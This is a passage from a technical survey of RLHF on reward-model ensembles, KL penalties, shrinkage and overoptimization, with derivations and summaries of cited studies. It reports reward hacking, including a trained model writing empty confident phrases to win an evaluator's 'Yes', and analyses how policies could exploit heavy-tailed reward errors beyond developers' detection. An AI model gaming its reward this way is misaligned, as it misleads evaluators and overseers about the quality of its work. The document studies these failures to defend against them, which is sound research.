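Hahami and colleagues report no experiments. They stress that the variance is useful only if it tracks how wrong the reward model might be, which is harder to achieve with standard training data. Annotators can split 51 to 49 on one pair of responses and 99 to 1 on another, and both pairs can get the same label, so the reward model is trained without information about which judgments were close.

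Ensembles have a further limit, which Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyze mathematically. They divide each model's error into a part c that all J models share and an individual part u. The error of the ensemble's mean then has variance

Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

while the disagreement between models depends only on Var(u). If every model overrates long answers by the same amount, they agree perfectly about a long answer and the estimated variance is zero. Hahami and colleagues' adversary cannot help, because moving probability to a score that no model gave would cost an infinite KL divergence. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can reveal a shared error. Raising the true quality of some responses and lowering every model's error by the same amount would leave all the scores unchanged.

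Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues reach a matching conclusion about the trained policy in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026). Suppose developers average n independently drawn reward models and compute the tilted policy exactly. If the models' errors average zero, the gap between the policy's true reward and what training on the true reward would achieve shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If the models share a bias, the policy approaches the one that is optimal for the biased average, and adding more models does not remove the bias.

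Even for errors that its members do not share, an ensemble is not always the best measure of uncertainty. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared methods by testing each on the half of the test responses for which it estimated the least uncertainty. On HelpSteer, a dataset of rated responses, an ensemble's predictions explained 39.5% of the variation in ratings, compared with 54.3% for their own method, which predicts a range of rewards and calibrates it on held-out data. A model without uncertainty estimates, tested on randomly chosen halves, explained 35.7%. They claim in the abstract that their method reduces reward hacking, but they report results only for reward prediction and leave broader tests in reinforcement learning to future work.

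*RewardUQ* (Yang, Stante and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of ensemble with two other ways of estimating uncertainty and found none consistently best. The size of the underlying language model, and whether it had already been trained as a reward model, mattered more than the method. The paper did not test the estimates in reinforcement learning either.

### Ensembles under optimization

Selecting answers or training on an ensemble's scores is a harder test than predicting ratings, because optimization favors answers that the ensemble still overrates. Afrin and Shihab had a small language model write 32 answers to each of 120 grade-school math test problems, then used five reward models to select one answer per problem. Selecting by the mean score gave a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems. Using the minimum score or an uncertainty penalty gave 10.8% in each case, a difference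 well within the margin of error. Using five reward models instead of one raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points on average. The small language model solved only about 3% of the problems it attempted, so the test could easily have missed a moderate advantage from using the minimum or the penalty.

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a language model on similar problems. The reward was based on the probability an evaluator model gave to "Yes" when asked "Is the answer correct?" With one evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, then fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging four evaluators made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed because most of them gave high probabilities of "Yes" to the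 same kind of empty reasoning. The stated objective had no KL penalty, so the experiment shows only the effect of using an ensemble without one.

Showing the evaluator the correct answers to 1% of the training problems largely prevented the collapse. This fits Afrin and Shihab's proof, since known answers provide outside evidence about errors that evaluators share, which adding more evaluators cannot provide.

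Earlier experiments with the KL penalty also found shared errors. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, from five pretraining runs with five rounds of fine-tuning each. Ensembles from different pretraining runs worked better than ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning, and both beat single models. Using the lowest reward in the ensemble was generally worse than the other rules they tried, including the mean, the median and the mean minus the standard deviation. Yet models trained to summarize accurately still wrote summaries that were too short, models trained for general summary quality wrote ones that were too long, and assistants trained for helpfulness overused stock formats. All the reward models in an ensemble made similar mistakes about such responses.

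Coste and colleagues had found more encouraging results a few months earlier. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters as the true reward, had it label pairs of responses, and flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators. They then trained an ensemble of five much smaller reward models on these labels. This setup tests random label noise and the limits of small models, but not the systematic biases of human judges, so it favors ensembles.

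Without a KL penalty, taking the minimum or penalizing the variance reduced overoptimization in reinforcement learning but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.01 stopped it with no notable loss of performance. With a single reward model, stopping it required β = 0.2, and the final policy was clearly worse by the true reward. A KL penalty strong enough to work alone also discourages unusual responses that the reward model scores correctly. An uncertainty penalty can lower the scores of responses on which the models disagree without penalizing those correctly scored ones.

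## When does a KL penalty equal shrinkage of the reward?

The comparison with tempering suggested that a noisier reward calls for a larger β, but not how much larger. We can calculate this exactly when true rewards and errors are normally distributed and every response's score is equally noisy. Training on the raw scores then gives the same policy as training on shrunken scores with a smaller β, and the ratio of the two βs depends only on the noise. But the noise only scales up the smaller β, which must already be positive for some other reason.

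### Replacing an uncertain reward with its mean

Suppose a designer wants to maximize E_π[r] − β₀·KL(π‖π₀), where r is the true reward. The coefficient β₀ reflects the designer's reasons for staying close to the reference policy other than reward error, such as avoiding a loss of variety. The designer doesn't know the true rewards, but the scores and a prior give a posterior distribution for each r(y), with mean μ(y).

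For any fixed policy, the average true reward is Σ π(y)·r(y). This sum is linear in the unknown rewards, so averaging it over the posterior replaces each r(y) with its posterior mean μ(y). The KL term contains no rewards, so it stays the same. The designer should therefore maximize E_π[μ] − β₀·KL(π‖π₀), and the solution is the tilted policy proportional to π₀(y)·exp(μ(y)/β₀). This policy depends on the posterior only through the means, not through how uncertain each reward is.

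Ramachandran and Amir proved the version of this result without a KL term for agents that act over many steps, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A policy's value is linear in the rewards, so the best policy under an uncertain reward function is the optimal policy for the mean reward function. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the same argument to minimize Bayesian regret, the average shortfall from what the optimal policy for the true reward would earn.

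This designer therefore has no use for the optimistic and pessimistic effective rewards that Hahami and colleagues derived, but the optimistic one answers a slightly different question. In *Steered Not Stirred*, Sargood, Gallup and colleagues (2026) ask which function of several imperfect scores brings the tilted policy closest to the ideal policy, the one that the true reward would produce. They measure closeness by a KL divergence averaged over the ideal policy's responses, and by that measure the best score is the optimistic effective reward with β₀ in place of β. The designer's shortfall is β₀ times the divergence in the other direction, averaged over the trained policy's responses, and the mean is exactly the right score for minimizing it.

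Using the mean and using the optimistic score give increasingly similar policies as the penalty grows. Sargood and colleagues prove that the extra divergence from using the mean shrinks as 1/β₀⁴, while the main part of the divergence shrinks only as 1/β₀². If the noise is normal and equal across responses, the two policies are the same at every β₀, because every response then has the same posterior variance and the optimistic score adds the same constant to each.

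### The multiplier

In the normal model from the discussion of shrinkage, the posterior mean is m + λ(r̂ − m), with λ = τ²/(τ² + σ²). The part that does not depend on r̂ is the same for every response, so it drops out of the tilted policy, leaving

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)·exp(λ·r̂(y)/β₀).

This is also the tilted policy for the raw proxy reward at

β = β₀/λ = β₀·(1 + σ²/τ²).

In this model, a KL penalty on the raw reward is exactly equivalent to shrinkage. The multiplier is 1.25 if the noise has half the standard deviation of the true rewards, 2 if the standard deviations are equal, and 5 if the noise has twice the standard deviation. The prompt changes in *SAGE*, for which λ was about 0.28, would need a multiplier of about 3.6.

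The variances in this formula are calculated across responses to the same prompt, so an error that all those responses share does not count toward σ². If some prompts have noisier scores than others, they need different values of β. With β₀ = 0.1, a prompt with σ/τ = 0.5 needs β = 0.125 and one with σ/τ = 2 needs β = 0.5, so a single β for the whole training run will be wrong for at least one of them.

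The prior mean must also be the same for every response to a prompt. If the designer expects some responses to be better before seeing any scores, the exponent also contains a term (1 − λ)·m(y)/β₀, which changing β cannot reproduce.

Normalizing the scores to variance 1 on text from the reference policy, as Ziegler and colleagues did, reduces the multiplier for β. Noise adds to the variance of the raw scores, so normalization divides the scores of a noisier model by a larger number. This already shrinks the scores partway, so for a given τ, β has to be multiplied only by the square root of the original multiplier. When σ = τ, that is a factor of 1.41 instead of 2.

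The scores may also have been shrunk already. The formula assumes that the error is independent of the true reward, as when random noise is added to it. But with enough data, a reward model trained by least squares to predict true ratings outputs the average true rating given its inputs, which is already the posterior mean. Raising β to correct for noise would then shrink the scores twice. Sargood and colleagues show that the best fit to rankings can differ from the conditional mean, so a reward model fitted to comparisons is not guaranteed to output the posterior mean.

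A developer can test whether the scores need further shrinkage by collecting true ratings for a sample of reference responses and regressing the ratings on the scores. In the normal model, the slope of this regression is λ, and a slope of one means that the scores need no further shrinkage. Sargood and colleagues fit a similar regression with several scores at once. In their image experiments, they used 32 true ratings per prompt to learn a weighted sum of four proxy scores. Across the seven prompts in the main comparison, the average true reward with this weighted sum was 1.27 points from that of the ideal tilted distribution, compared with 2.57 points for the best single proxy.

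### Where the original price comes from

If β₀ is zero, β₀·(1 + σ²/τ²) is also zero, however noisy the reward is. A designer who cares only about true reward should then choose the response with the highest posterior mean, and equal noise does not change which response that is. Ramachandran and Amir similarly observe that multiplying all rewards by a positive constant leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Equal noise therefore justifies strengthening an existing penalty but not introducing one.

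Several other considerations could justify a positive β₀. *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (2025) gives two purposes for the penalty, maintaining linguistic competence and preventing reward hacking, but only the first can set β₀. Preventing reward hacking is a response to reward error, so a designer who included it in β₀ and then applied the multiplier would count the error twice. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe the KL divergence as a stand-in for how much of the original model's general capability remains after training, and preserving that capability could also justify a positive β₀.

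Developers disagree about whether such a penalty is always necessary. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that some recent methods for training on automatically checkable answers omit the penalty to allow larger changes in the policy, while other work finds that a carefully designed penalty improves both reasoning and stability. The paper keeps the penalty, partly because the optimal policy would otherwise be degenerate, which is the collapse argument again. Suppose a developer has dropped the penalty because β₀ is zero, then learns that the answer checker makes random errors, equally often and equally large on all responses. Learning this would not be a reason to restore the penalty.

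### What tilting does to reward and noise

The normal model also shows how much true reward a given penalty yields. Suppose that, among responses from the reference policy, true rewards have variance τ² and errors are independent of them with variance σ². Tilting multiplies the probability of each response by exp(r̂/β), which is exp(r/β)·exp(ε/β), so it acts on the two parts separately. Taking the mean true reward as zero, the density of r becomes proportional to

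exp(−r²/(2τ²) + r/β).

Completing the square turns this into a normal density with the same variance and a mean of τ²/β. In the same way, the mean error rises by σ²/β. The proxy gain is the sum of the two, and the divergence from the reference policy is

KL = (τ² + σ²)/(2β²).

The table gives the results for τ = σ = 1. The last column subtracts the designer's loss from divergence, with β₀ = 0.5. All the figures are calculated from these assumptions, not measured.

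| β | Proxy gain | True gain | KL (nats) | True gain − 0.5·KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 4 | 16 | −4 |

At β = 0.5, the gain predicted from the scores is 4, but the true gain is only 2. Multiplying the predicted gain by λ, which is 0.5 here, gives the true gain. However, the true reward keeps rising as the penalty weakens, and at β = 0.25 the true gain doubles to 4. Shrinkage therefore corrects the predicted gain without changing which penalty is best for a designer who wants only true reward.

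When the weight β₀ on KL divergence is positive, shrinkage affects the choice of policy, although it still doesn't change the ranking of responses. The last column is highest at β = 1, which is β₀ times the multiplier of 2. A designer who ignored the noise and trained at β = 0.5 would do no better than with the untrained model. In general, training at β₀ on the raw scores has a net value of (τ² − σ²)/(2β₀). This is negative when the noise variance exceeds the variance of the true rewards, so not training would then be better.

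*Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (Karczewski, Blohm and colleagues, 2026), a paper about steering image and molecule generators, contains a result that leads to the same conclusion. Let R² = 1 − Var(true reward − approximate reward) / Var(true reward). If the two rewards are jointly normal under the reference policy, the KL divergence between the policy tilted by the approximate reward and the ideal policy is (1 − R²) times the divergence between the reference policy and the ideal one. For raw scores with σ = τ, R² is zero, so training leaves the policy as far from the ideal as it started. Shrinking the scores raises R² to λ, which is 0.5 here, and halves the divergence. Larger noise makes R² negative for raw scores, but for shrunken scores R² always equals λ, which is never negative.

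Noise also increases the KL divergence needed to reach a given true gain. At β = 0.5, the true gain is 2 at a divergence of 4 nats. A noiseless reward would give the same gain at 2 nats, because the other 2 nats come from favoring responses whose reward errors happen to be positive. For a fixed divergence K, the true gain is √λ·τ·√(2K).

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that no policy can gain more than τ·√(2K) when true rewards are independent and normal and the reference policy contains no information about them. At 4 nats this limit is 2.83, compared with a true gain of 2 with the noisy scores in the table. The paper also proves a second limit, which depends on the amount of preference data and not on K. Responses that appear in no comparison keep the prior mean as their expected reward, so choosing among them yields no expected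 gain. But the true gain in the table grows without limit as β falls, because scores in that model are assumed to remain equally informative about ever better responses.

The normal model is an idealization, but it may be a reasonable one. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on its preferences. Their formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results, and they conclude that optimizing a reward model resembles choosing among independent normal draws using noisy comparisons. The assumption of normality is least secure when β is small. At β = 0.5, about one in 430 samples from the reference policy would score above the tilted policy's average, and at β = 0.25 only about one in 130 million would. Ordinary sampling from the reference policy can't establish whether rewards and errors are still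 normal that far into the tail.

### Independent noise and the missing downturn

Overoptimization means that the true reward eventually falls while the proxy reward keeps rising. The table has no such turning point because of an identity that *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derives for a proxy equal to the true reward plus independent noise. When the true reward and the noise are both normally distributed and the noise averages zero, responses with proxy reward s have an average true reward of m + λ(s − m), as in shrinkage. The paper proves this from the covariance of r and r̂, and shows that it also holds approximately for noise of any shape that stays within a sufficiently narrow range.

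The resulting disappointment is called regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Since λ is positive, a higher proxy score always means a higher average true reward. Gao and colleagues conclude that if regressional Goodhart were the only problem, the true reward would keep rising with the proxy score. It did not in their experiments, so either the noise violated the assumptions or there was another kind of error.

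In the normal model, the proxy gain and the true gain are both proportional to the square root of the KL divergence, and the ratio of their slopes is λ. Gao and colleagues measure how much regressional Goodhart has occurred by the difference between the slope of the proxy reward and the linear part of the true reward's curve. The later decline in true reward needs a separate explanation.

Their identity does not cover all independent noise. Suppose true rewards are standard normal and each error is +2 or −2 with equal probability. A response with a proxy reward of 0.5 then has a true reward of 2.5 or −1.5, and −1.5 is about seven times as likely because it is closer to the mean. The average true reward is therefore −1.02 for responses with a proxy reward of 0.5, and by the same calculation it is +1.02 for those with a proxy reward of −0.5. Between these two scores, the average true reward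 falls as the proxy reward rises.

Even this noise cannot cause a downturn in true reward under the tilted policy. If r and ε are independent among the reference policy's responses, they remain independent after tilting, because exp(r̂/β) is the product of a term in r and a term in ε. The true rewards then have the same distribution as if the policy had been tilted by r itself at the same β, so their average rises whenever β falls. The shape of the noise affects only the KL divergence from the reference policy and the size of the overestimate.

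This argument requires the normalizing constant Z to be finite, so it fails for heavy-tailed errors, the subject of *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). It also requires the errors to be independent of the true reward. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, whether or not the errors are independent, the gain in true reward from tilting by any proxy is the covariance, among the reference policy's responses, between the true reward and the factor by which tilting changes each response's probability. If r and r̂ are jointly normal, this equals Cov(r, r̂)/β. With independent errors, Cov(r, r̂) is τ², which gives the τ²/β found above. If the errors tend to be high where the true reward is low, Cov(r, r̂) is smaller and can be negative, in which case weakening the penalty always lowers the true reward.

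### Unequal noise

The penalty matches shrinkage only when all responses to a prompt share one λ. Suppose response A has an estimated reward of 1 with error variance 0.1, and response B has an estimated reward of 2 with error variance 4. The prior mean is 0 and τ² is 1. The shrinkage weight is 1/1.1, or 0.91, for A and 1/5, or 0.20, for B. The posterior means are 0.91 and 0.40, so A is the better choice. Under these assumptions, A's true reward has about a 70% chance of being higher than B's.

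With a KL penalty on the raw scores, the scores affect the policy only through B's one-point lead. The table shows the probability of A for two reference policies, again calculated from the stated assumptions. The last row shows the policy the designer would want at β₀ = 0.5, with each score shrunk by its own weight.

| Policy | If π₀(A) = 0.5 | If π₀(A) = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores, β = 0.25 | 0.018 | 0.142 |
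| Raw scores, β = 0.5 | 0.119 | 0.549 |
| Raw scores, β = 1 | 0.269 | 0.768 |
| Raw scores, β = 5 | 0.450 | 0.880 |
| Shrunken scores, β₀ = 0.5 | 0.735 | 0.961 |

With equal reference probabilities, B stays ahead at every β, like the noisier response in the earlier example. If the reference policy writes A nine times as often as B, A stays ahead as long as exp(1/β) is less than 9, which means β above about 0.46. But A stays ahead because the reference policy favors it, not because the penalty accounts for the noise in B's score. A reference policy that favored B would make B even more likely. Increasing β can't produce the shrunken result in either column, because it can at most return A's probability to its reference value of 0.5 or 0.9.

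In a study of statistical ranking methods, Lin, Louis and colleagues state a condition under which such reversals cannot happen. Ranking by raw estimates and ranking by posterior means agree when the posterior distributions are stochastically ordered, meaning that for any two options, one is at least as likely as the other to exceed every threshold. Equal normal noise satisfies this condition because the posteriors then differ only in their means. A and B do not satisfy it, because A is more likely to have a true reward above 0.5 (91% compared with 46%), but B is more likely to have one above 2 (3.7% compared with 0.02%).

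Statisticians have long allowed for unequal noise. The model Mudd and colleagues use for online experiments adjusts the prior variance by a separate factor for each experiment, so some estimates shrink more than others. The equivalent in language model training would be to multiply each score by its own λ before applying the penalty. That requires an estimate of the noise in every score, which the uncertainty estimates in the previous section are meant to provide.

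Errors can also be concentrated on responses that the reference policy rarely produces. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a case with one good response, which the reference policy nearly always produces, and many bad ones that share the remaining probability. Suppose the bad responses make up 1% of samples and have a true reward of −1, but the reward model gives them +1 and correctly gives the good response 0. The average squared error on samples from the reference policy is only 0.04, so the reward model looks accurate. At β = 0.2, however, the tilted policy produces bad responses 60% of the time.

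No choice of β makes the penalty equal to shrinkage in this case. The best estimate of the true reward is the score with its sign reversed, so the regression slope is −1 and the formula β₀/λ gives a negative coefficient. The average error on reference samples also poorly predicts how much is lost by training on the raw scores. Under equal normal noise, a designer with β₀ = 0.2 who did this would lose σ²/(2β₀) relative to training on the true reward. With the error variance measured on reference samples, that formula gives a loss of 0.10, but the actual loss is 1.02.

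Dandapanthula and colleagues prove an upper limit on this loss that holds for any errors. The limit is the same expression multiplied by a coverage factor. This factor is the largest ratio between a response's probability under any policy between the trained and the ideal one and its rate in the samples used to measure the error. Here the factor is 60, so the limit is 5.9. They conclude that developers should collect human labels on responses drawn from a distribution that covers those training might favor, instead of from the base model alone.

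## Does the penalty protect against the worst reward errors?

The penalty matches shrinkage only when scores are normal and equally noisy. A developer who knows less about the errors might settle for a weaker guarantee, a limit on how far the average proxy reward can exceed the average true reward. The KL penalty provides this limit if large errors are rare enough among the reference policy's responses. The limit holds for every policy, whether or not the errors depend on the true reward. But it can be too loose to be useful, and the penalty provides no limit when errors are heavy-tailed.

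### A limit on the overestimate

The proof uses the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, a standard result about KL divergence. For any function f of the responses and any policy π,

E_π[f] ≤ KL(π‖π₀) + ln E_π₀[exp(f)].

It follows from Jensen's inequality in the same way as the evidence lower bound, with f in place of r̂/β. Setting f = ε/β and multiplying by β gives

E_π[ε] ≤ β·KL(π‖π₀) + β·ln E_π₀[exp(ε/β)].

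The left side is the average overestimate under the new policy. The last term depends only on errors among the reference policy's responses, so it is the same for every π. Suppose that these errors average zero and are sub-Gaussian with scale σ, meaning that E_π₀[exp(tε)] is at most exp(t²σ²/2) for every t. Large errors are then about as rare as under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, or rarer, and

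E_π[ε] ≤ β·KL + σ²/(2β).

Subtracting the overestimate from the average proxy reward gives

E_π[r] ≥ J(π) − σ²/(2β).

Training that raises the penalized objective J therefore raises a guaranteed minimum for the true reward. Unlike the collapse argument, this reason for the penalty directly concerns reward error.

The inequality holds for every positive β, not only the one used in training. For a given policy, the limit is tightest at β = σ/√(2·KL), where its two terms are equal and add up to σ√(2·KL). With σ = 1 and a divergence of 8 nats, this β is 0.25, each term is 2, and the overestimate is at most 4.

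*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves the same bound for rewards instead of errors. If the reward is sub-Gaussian under the reference policy, no training algorithm can raise its average by more than σ√(2·KL). The paper also shows that choosing the best of n samples produces a divergence of at most ln n − (n−1)/n. For ten samples that is 1.40 nats, which limits the overestimate to 1.67 standard deviations. The actual overestimate for ten equally good options was 1.54, so the bound is fairly tight when the options differ only in noise.

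The bound is looser when true rewards also vary. In the normal model with τ = σ = 1, training at β = 0.25 gave a proxy gain of 8 and a true gain of 4 at 16 nats, an overestimate of 4. The bound allows an overestimate of up to 5.66, so it guarantees a true gain of only 2.34.

The guarantee also doesn't determine how strong the penalty should be in that model. The limit for the policy trained at β = 0.25 is tightest at β = 0.18. Retraining at 0.18 gives a policy with a higher guaranteed gain, but its limit is tightest at a still smaller β, so repeating the process moves β toward zero. The process ends only if the scores stop being normally distributed somewhere in the tail.

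σ is harder to estimate than it looks because it can be much larger than the standard deviation of the errors. In the earlier example of a reward model that overrates 1% of responses by 2 points, the standard deviation is 0.20, but the smallest valid σ is 0.65. Training at β = 0.2 moves the policy 2.1 nats from the reference and raises the average error by 1.18. With σ = 0.65, the formula gives a correct upper limit of 1.34 on this increase. Using the standard deviation instead gives a limit of 0.41, which is less than the actual increase.

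Some light-tailed errors are not sub-Gaussian, because their tails fall off only exponentially. For these errors, Mroueh's limit has an extra term c·KL, where c measures how slowly the tail falls. With σ = 1 and c = 0.5, the limit at a KL of 8 nats doubles from 4 to 8. For a fixed penalty coefficient β, the corresponding limit is β·KL + σ²/(2(β − c)). It applies only if β is greater than c, and a weaker penalty guarantees no limit.

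### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds also contain a KL divergence from a prior, but they cover a different error. London and Sandler (2018), in *Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, prove a PAC-Bayes bound for learning from logged data, such as a streaming service's records of its recommendations and users' responses. They treat a policy as a distribution Q over hypotheses, which are usually settings of a model's parameters. Each hypothesis assigns one action to every situation. With high probability, the policy's estimated performance exceeds its true performance by at most an amount that grows with KL(Q‖P), the divergence of Q from the prior P, and shrinks with more logged observations. The prior must not depend on the observed data, but it can represent the logging policy, which collected the data.

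Even with that choice, the bound does not directly support the RLHF penalty, because keeping the responses close to the reference does not by itself make the PAC-Bayes term small. Different distributions over parameters can produce the same policy, so KL(Q‖P) can be large even when the two policies behave identically. *Semi-supervised Batch Learning From Logged Data* (2022) does interpret the divergence as one between policies when the prior equals the logging policy, and *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) likewise associates the prior with the logging policy and Q with the new one.

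The logged rewards in this setting are also real observations. The danger is that a policy looks good by chance on a limited sample, which becomes less likely with more data. A reward model that systematically overrates long answers would keep doing so no matter how many of its scores the developer collected.

### An adversary inside the penalty

Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, describe penalized training as a game between an agent that chooses a policy and an imaginary adversary that changes the reward function to lower the agent's reward. The adversary is penalized for its changes, and when the agent's penalty is of the KL type, the adversary's penalty grows exponentially with the size of a reduction. Husain and colleagues prove that the best value of the penalized training objective equals the value of this game. Unlike Hahami and colleagues'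 adversary, this one is already implicit in the KL penalty.

Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, replace the price with a fixed set of allowed changes. For a KL penalty, the adversary may subtract any amounts Δ(y) from the rewards that satisfy

Σ π₀(y)·exp(Δ(y)/β) ≤ 1.

The Donsker–Varadhan inequality then gives E_π[Δ] ≤ β·KL, so the policy's average reward after any allowed change is at least J(π). The most damaging change is Δ(y) = β·ln(π(y)/π₀(y)), which lowers the policy's average reward by exactly β·KL.

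If the reference policy writes only two responses, A and B, equally often, and they score 1 and 0, then at β = 1 the tilted policy writes A 73% of the time. The adversary's best move is to subtract 0.38 from A's reward and add 0.62 to B's, which leaves both at 0.62. In general, the worst-case reward is r̂(y) − β·ln(π*(y)/π₀(y)), which is the same for every response. Husain and colleagues also prove that the penalized policy is optimal for this reward. For single responses, the guaranteed minimum is more useful than that result, because every policy is optimal when all rewards are equal.

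Under the constraint, the adversary must offset reductions in some rewards with increases in others. In a small grid world that Brekelmans and colleagues tested, an agent earned 5 points for reaching a goal and lost 1 for stepping in water. Next to the goal, the adversary lowered the reward for moving toward it and raised the reward for moving toward the water. A larger β allows larger changes, so the policy is robust to more reward changes, but its guaranteed reward is lower.

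The adversary can lower the reward most for rare responses. If a class of responses has total probability p under the reference policy, the adversary can lower the reward of the whole class by at most β·ln(1/p). At β = 0.25, that limit is 1.73 points for a class that appears once in a thousand samples and 3.45 for one that appears once in a million.

Real reward errors do not fit this description well. Errors that average zero under the reference policy violate the constraint unless they are all zero, because the average of exp(ε/β) otherwise exceeds one. Subtracting the constant β·ln E_π₀[exp(ε/β)] from every error satisfies the constraint but lowers the guaranteed reward by the same amount. For sub-Gaussian errors, this constant is at most σ²/(2β), the same term as before. The adversarial guarantee is therefore the Donsker–Varadhan limit in another form and adds no protection.

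The adversary's most damaging change to the rewards also depends only on how much the policy has raised each response's probability. But a reward model's errors depend on features of the text, such as length or confident phrasing. It can badly overrate responses that the reference policy writes very often, where the adversary has the least room to lower rewards.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The guarantee requires E_π₀[exp(ε/β)] to be finite. For heavy-tailed errors, this expectation is infinite at every β. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty can then fail badly, because there are policies with arbitrarily high proxy reward, arbitrarily small divergence from the reference, and almost no gain in true reward.

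Their proof constructs such a policy. Choose a high threshold t, and raise the probability of all responses with errors above t until they make up a share c/t of the output. These responses contribute at least c/t × t = c to the average error, however high the threshold is. If the reference policy produces them with probability q, the divergence is approximately

(c/t)·ln(c/(t·q)).

Raising t makes the responses rarer, so ln(1/q) grows, but the policy also needs fewer of them. For heavy tails, ln(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks toward zero. The table gives the divergence in nats, calculated from the exact formula, for c = 10 and three kinds of error. The probability of an error above x is 1/x³ for the power law and exp(−x) for the exponential. The normal errors have a standard deviation of one.

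| Threshold t | Share of output above t | Power law | Exponential | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 10.0 | 50,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 | 5,000,000 |

If errors are normally distributed, the policy can achieve an increase of 10 with a smaller KL divergence, 50 nats, by shifting toward many moderately overrated responses instead. No method brings the divergence needed for that increase close to zero.

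The true reward barely changes because the policy behaves like the reference policy almost all the time. If the true reward is sub-Gaussian with scale 1, Mroueh's formula limits its change to 0.20 at a divergence of 0.020 nats and to 0.024 at 0.0003 nats. This part of the argument does not require the errors to be independent of the true reward.

With light-tailed, independent errors, by contrast, the average true reward rises as β falls. Kwa and colleagues prove that it rises without limit if the true reward has no upper bound. Their theorem assumes that an optimal policy exists at every β, which excludes exponential tails. In the table's exponential column, each extra point of error adds about one nat of KL divergence. At any β below 1, this raises the measured reward more than the penalty, so the penalized objective has no maximum.

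A model that writes texts of limited length has finitely many possible responses, so its errors cannot strictly be heavy-tailed, but they can behave as if they were. In the earlier example of a million sentences, one of which the reward model mistakenly scores at 100,000, the errors have a standard deviation of about 100, but the smallest valid σ is about 19,000.

The construction shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that proxy reward and divergence both grow without limit, in which case the true reward might grow too. They are more pessimistic about training that holds the divergence near a target, as Ziegler and colleagues did. Under a fixed limit, a policy can offset the added divergence from more extreme errors either by exploiting them less often or by letting the quality of its other responses fall. They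 argue that once the proxy reward is high, letting quality fall increases it more.

*Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, the forum post that presented the result, drew a similar objection. To learn such a policy, the model would have to produce some of the extreme responses during training, and developers could easily spot rewards that large. One of the researchers conceded the point and changed "impossible" to "difficult" in the post's claim about detection. The remaining worry was that future training methods might let an agent learn from situations it only simulates internally, where nobody would see the outliers. The table supports the objection. At t = 10,000, the reference policy would produce a response above the threshold once in a trillion samples, so ordinary sampling would almost certainly never find one.

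The post suggests limiting how much the policy can raise the probability of any response. This works even for heavy-tailed errors, because the average error can then grow only by a fixed factor. The post also suggests bounding the reward, which works too but can introduce its own error. For example, an agent that trades stocks for a clipped profit has no incentive to consider very large gains and losses.

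### Tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a small model built on Pythia 1.4B. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the small model's scores looked approximately normal. Starling's were ambiguous, with an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. On 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, a more realistic reference policy, Starling's scores looked approximately normal.

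They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that wrote the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 points of reward, with a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the reference policy. But the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and all these tests measured rewards, not errors. Light-tailed rewards are evidence of light-tailed errors, but not proof, because a heavy tail in the errors could cancel one in the true reward.

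Newer measurements mostly agree. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examines the scores that a Skywork reward model gave to a small Llama model's answers to competition math questions. The full distributions had several peaks and were far from normal, but the top 20% of scores closely fitted a normal tail in all nine additional cases.

Such tests have limited power. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) gives the standard error for a common estimate of the tail's shape parameter, which is positive for power laws and zero for exponential tails. If the tail is the top 1% of 16,000 scores and the true parameter is zero, the standard error is about 0.08, so a slight power law would be hard to detect. Some heavy-tailed distributions, including the lognormal, also have a shape parameter of zero, so this estimate cannot distinguish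 them from light-tailed ones at any sample size.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, also report that common open reward models look light-tailed on familiar prompts, so they created heavy tails by raising a reward model's scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping their signs. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on these transformed scores with β = 1 and used a stronger reward model as the true reward. The true reward rose and then collapsed under the KL penalty, but it rose and leveled off under penalties based on Rényi divergence, which weights large increases in a response's probability more heavily.

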